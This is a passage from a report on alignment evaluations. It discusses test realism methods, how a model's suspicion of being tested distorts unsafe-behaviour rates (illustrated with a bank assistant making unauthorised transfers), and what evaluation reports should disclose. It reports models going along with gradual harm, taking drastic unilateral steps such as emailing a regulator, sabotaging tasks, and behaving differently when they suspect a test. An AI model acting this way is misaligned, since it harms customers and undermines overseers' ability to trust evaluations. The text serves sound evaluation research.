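Petri's filter checks each action against written criteria and changes only those that fall short, whereas critique refinement works on every action and relies on the target's own assessment of what looks real. In the programming scenarios, DISH combined with critique refinement had a higher win rate than the filter for every target. For GPT-5.5, the win rate stayed at 1% or less with the filter and rose to 9% with the combination. The comparison doesn't account for the extra resources the new methods need.

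In another comparison, the researchers did roughly match costs, letting the ordinary auditor continue for 235 turns instead of 30 and try several approaches. On Sonnet 4.6, the auditor's most realistic attempt had a win rate of 18%, compared with 28% for critique refinement on the same scenarios, but its most worrying attempt uncovered more misbehaviour. A tester who wants to find any misconduct may do better with more attempts, while one who worries that the model is behaving well only because it is being tested should prefer the more realistic sessions.

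More realistic tests made some models behave worse and others better. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse with critique refinement, often going along with harm that came up gradually in routine work. GPT-5.5 behaved better, largely because the realistic sessions left out the extreme situations in which it had taken drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator. Ahlqvist and colleagues also cite a study of Gemini agents in which more realistic surroundings and fewer nudges reduced sabotage to almost nothing. In each case, the situation changed along with the realism, so we can't attribute the new behaviour to less suspicion.

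Most of these win rates are still far below 50%. When Ahlqvist and colleagues re-created 50 real programming tasks, neither method alone reached 20% with Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.8. AISI came much closer to 50% in a similar test on older models. Newer models may be better at spotting simulations, though the two studies also used different records and simulations.

### What suspicion does to a result

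No method removes suspicion entirely, so testers have to decide how to interpret the runs that contain it. Suppose the bank's assistant goes through 200 simulated runs in which it could move money without permission. In 100 of them, it writes that the bank may be simulated or that somebody may be testing it, and it makes an unsafe transfer in 50 of those. In the other 100, it voices no suspicion and makes an unsafe transfer in 10. The reported unsafe rate would be 60 in 200, or 30%.

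The bank wants to know what the assistant would do in these situations if it took them for real. For the runs without suspicion, the answer is 10%, at least if silence means that the assistant suspected nothing. For the other half, nobody observed what it would have done. If $x$ is the unsafe rate that those runs would have had without suspicion, the overall rate is

$$R = 0.5x + 0.5 \times 0.10$$

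Since $x$ could be anything from 0 to 1, $R$ could be anywhere from 5% to 55%. Running the same test 10,000 times wouldn't narrow this range, because the test doesn't measure $x$. If the assistant was also suspicious in some of the silent runs, the range is even wider.

Assuming that suspicion affects the assistant in only one direction would narrow the range for $R$. If suspicion never makes the assistant less careful, $x$ is at least 50% and $R$ is between 30% and 55%. If suspicion never makes it more careful, perhaps because fake money can't hurt anyone, $R$ is between 5% and 30%. The steering results for Claude Sonnet 4.5 favour the first assumption and some of GPT-6 Astra's attacks favour the second, so we can't safely make either assumption about a new model.

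Dropping the 100 suspicious runs and reporting 10% assumes that $x$ is also 10%, which is true only if the suspicious runs were otherwise like the rest. Suppose that half of the runs involved a routine payment, and that the other half, the suspicious ones, involved an unguarded account with a large balance. Such an account might both look contrived and make unsafe transfers more likely. If the assistant made unsafe transfers from that account half of the time whether or not it was suspicious, the true rate would be 30%, and dropping those runs would remove most of the unsafe transfers from the results.

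Repeating a run until the assistant stops voicing suspicion has the same flaw, because it keeps only the runs without stated suspicion. Kissane and colleagues instructed Petri's auditor to roll back and rewrite its message whenever the target model suspected a test. This lowered the rate of stated suspicion in the final transcripts, but they abandoned the approach. The model may also have remained suspicious without saying so.

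A better way to narrow the range is an experiment like the one suggested earlier for the `transfer` function. It changes a single clue and compares all the runs of each version, so the result doesn't depend on which runs happened to contain a suspicious sentence, though it applies only to that clue.

### Whether misconduct counts when the model recognises a simulation

Even a tester who knew $x$ would have to decide how to treat the 50 unsafe transfers in the suspicious runs. One reason to discount them is that the assistant correctly recognised the money as fake and harmed nobody by moving it. If the assistant would have left real money alone, counting these runs overstates the risk to customers.

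The main argument for counting them is that models also make this judgement about real systems and sometimes get it wrong, as in the July 2026 incidents. OpenAI's detector misclassified 5.38% of real conversations as tests, which shows how easily a model can make such mistakes when asked to classify transcripts. In ordinary use, models rarely suggest unprompted that they are being tested, but even rare mistakes can matter if the model is otherwise well behaved.

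For example, suppose an assistant gets 100,000 real opportunities to move money without permission. It wrongly thinks that 0.76% of them are simulated, which was the rate of simulation awareness in OpenAI's internal programming traffic. If it misbehaves in half of those cases and in 0.1% of the rest, it will make about 479 unsafe transfers, 380 of them in cases it mistook for simulations. A test that discounted misconduct in recognised simulations would overlook the behaviour behind nearly four fifths of these transfers. The real rate of mistakes could be much lower for a bank, or higher if the opportunities look contrived.

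*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* makes a related argument about suspicion caused by the task. If an unusual task makes a model suspicious in a test, the same task will probably make it suspicious in deployment, so its behaviour in the test is still a fair guide. This is convincing when the test and the real work contain the same tasks, but less convincing for invented emergencies that no deployed model has yet faced. A model in a real job may also see evidence over several weeks that a short test doesn't provide.

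Anyone who discounts a model's bad behaviour because it recognised the simulation should discount its good behaviour for the same reason. If an assistant leaves a bank's money alone but writes that this is probably an ethics test, the bank has little reassurance that it would do the same with real money.

On balance, misconduct in a recognised simulation should count against a model when it breaks a clear limit, such as a ban on transfers without the customer's approval. Obeying that limit does no harm if the money is fake and protects the customer if it is real, so a model that ignores it is relying needlessly on a guess that the money is fake. Even so, the 30% in the example does not predict how often the assistant would misuse real accounts.

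### What a report should disclose

Readers can judge a result for themselves only if the report gives them the material to do so.

| What to disclose | Why readers need it |
|---|---|
| What produced the tool results, and whether it kept track of earlier calls | Contradictions may have revealed the simulation |
| What the model read about its tools, its permissions and whether the system was real | Behaviour may depend on these statements |
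| Any live connection to outside systems | The test could have harmed somebody |
| How often the model suspected a simulation, a test of skill or a test of conduct, with the unsafe rate for each | These suspicions can have different effects |
| How the testers looked for suspicion, and how much of the model's reasoning they could read | Silence may only mean that they couldn't see the reasoning |
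| Runs that the testers repeated, rolled back or left out | Selection can hide suspicion and misconduct |
| How they measured realism, and against which real records | The same test can look realistic or not, depending on the comparison |
| Who or what judged the runs, and how often people agreed | Different judges can give very different scores |

When an auditor rolls back a conversation and tries again, the measured rate of suspicion can depend heavily on how the attempts are counted. Suppose an auditor tries a scenario three times in one run, and the target model suspects a test in the first two attempts but not in the last. The run's suspicion rate is zero if only the final attempt counts, 100% if suspicion in any attempt is enough, and two thirds if the attempts are averaged. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* measures all three separately. Counting only the final attempt would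 make sense for checking whether the auditor can eventually produce a convincing scenario, but it would understate how often the model became suspicious.

The choice of judge can matter as much. Laskar and colleagues had five models grade the same customer-support conversations, and GPT-5.4 passed 33.8% of them according to one judge and 58.6% according to another. The judges agreed much more closely on the models' ranking than on how many conversations each model passed. Anthropic similarly warns that Petri's scores are rarely useful in absolute terms because they depend on the choice of scenarios. They are better suited to comparing models on the same scenarios.

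Reports should also include how often the model noticed the opportunity to misbehave. If the bank's assistant never opened the unguarded account, it made no unsafe transfer, but the test doesn't show whether it would have made one if it had opened the account.
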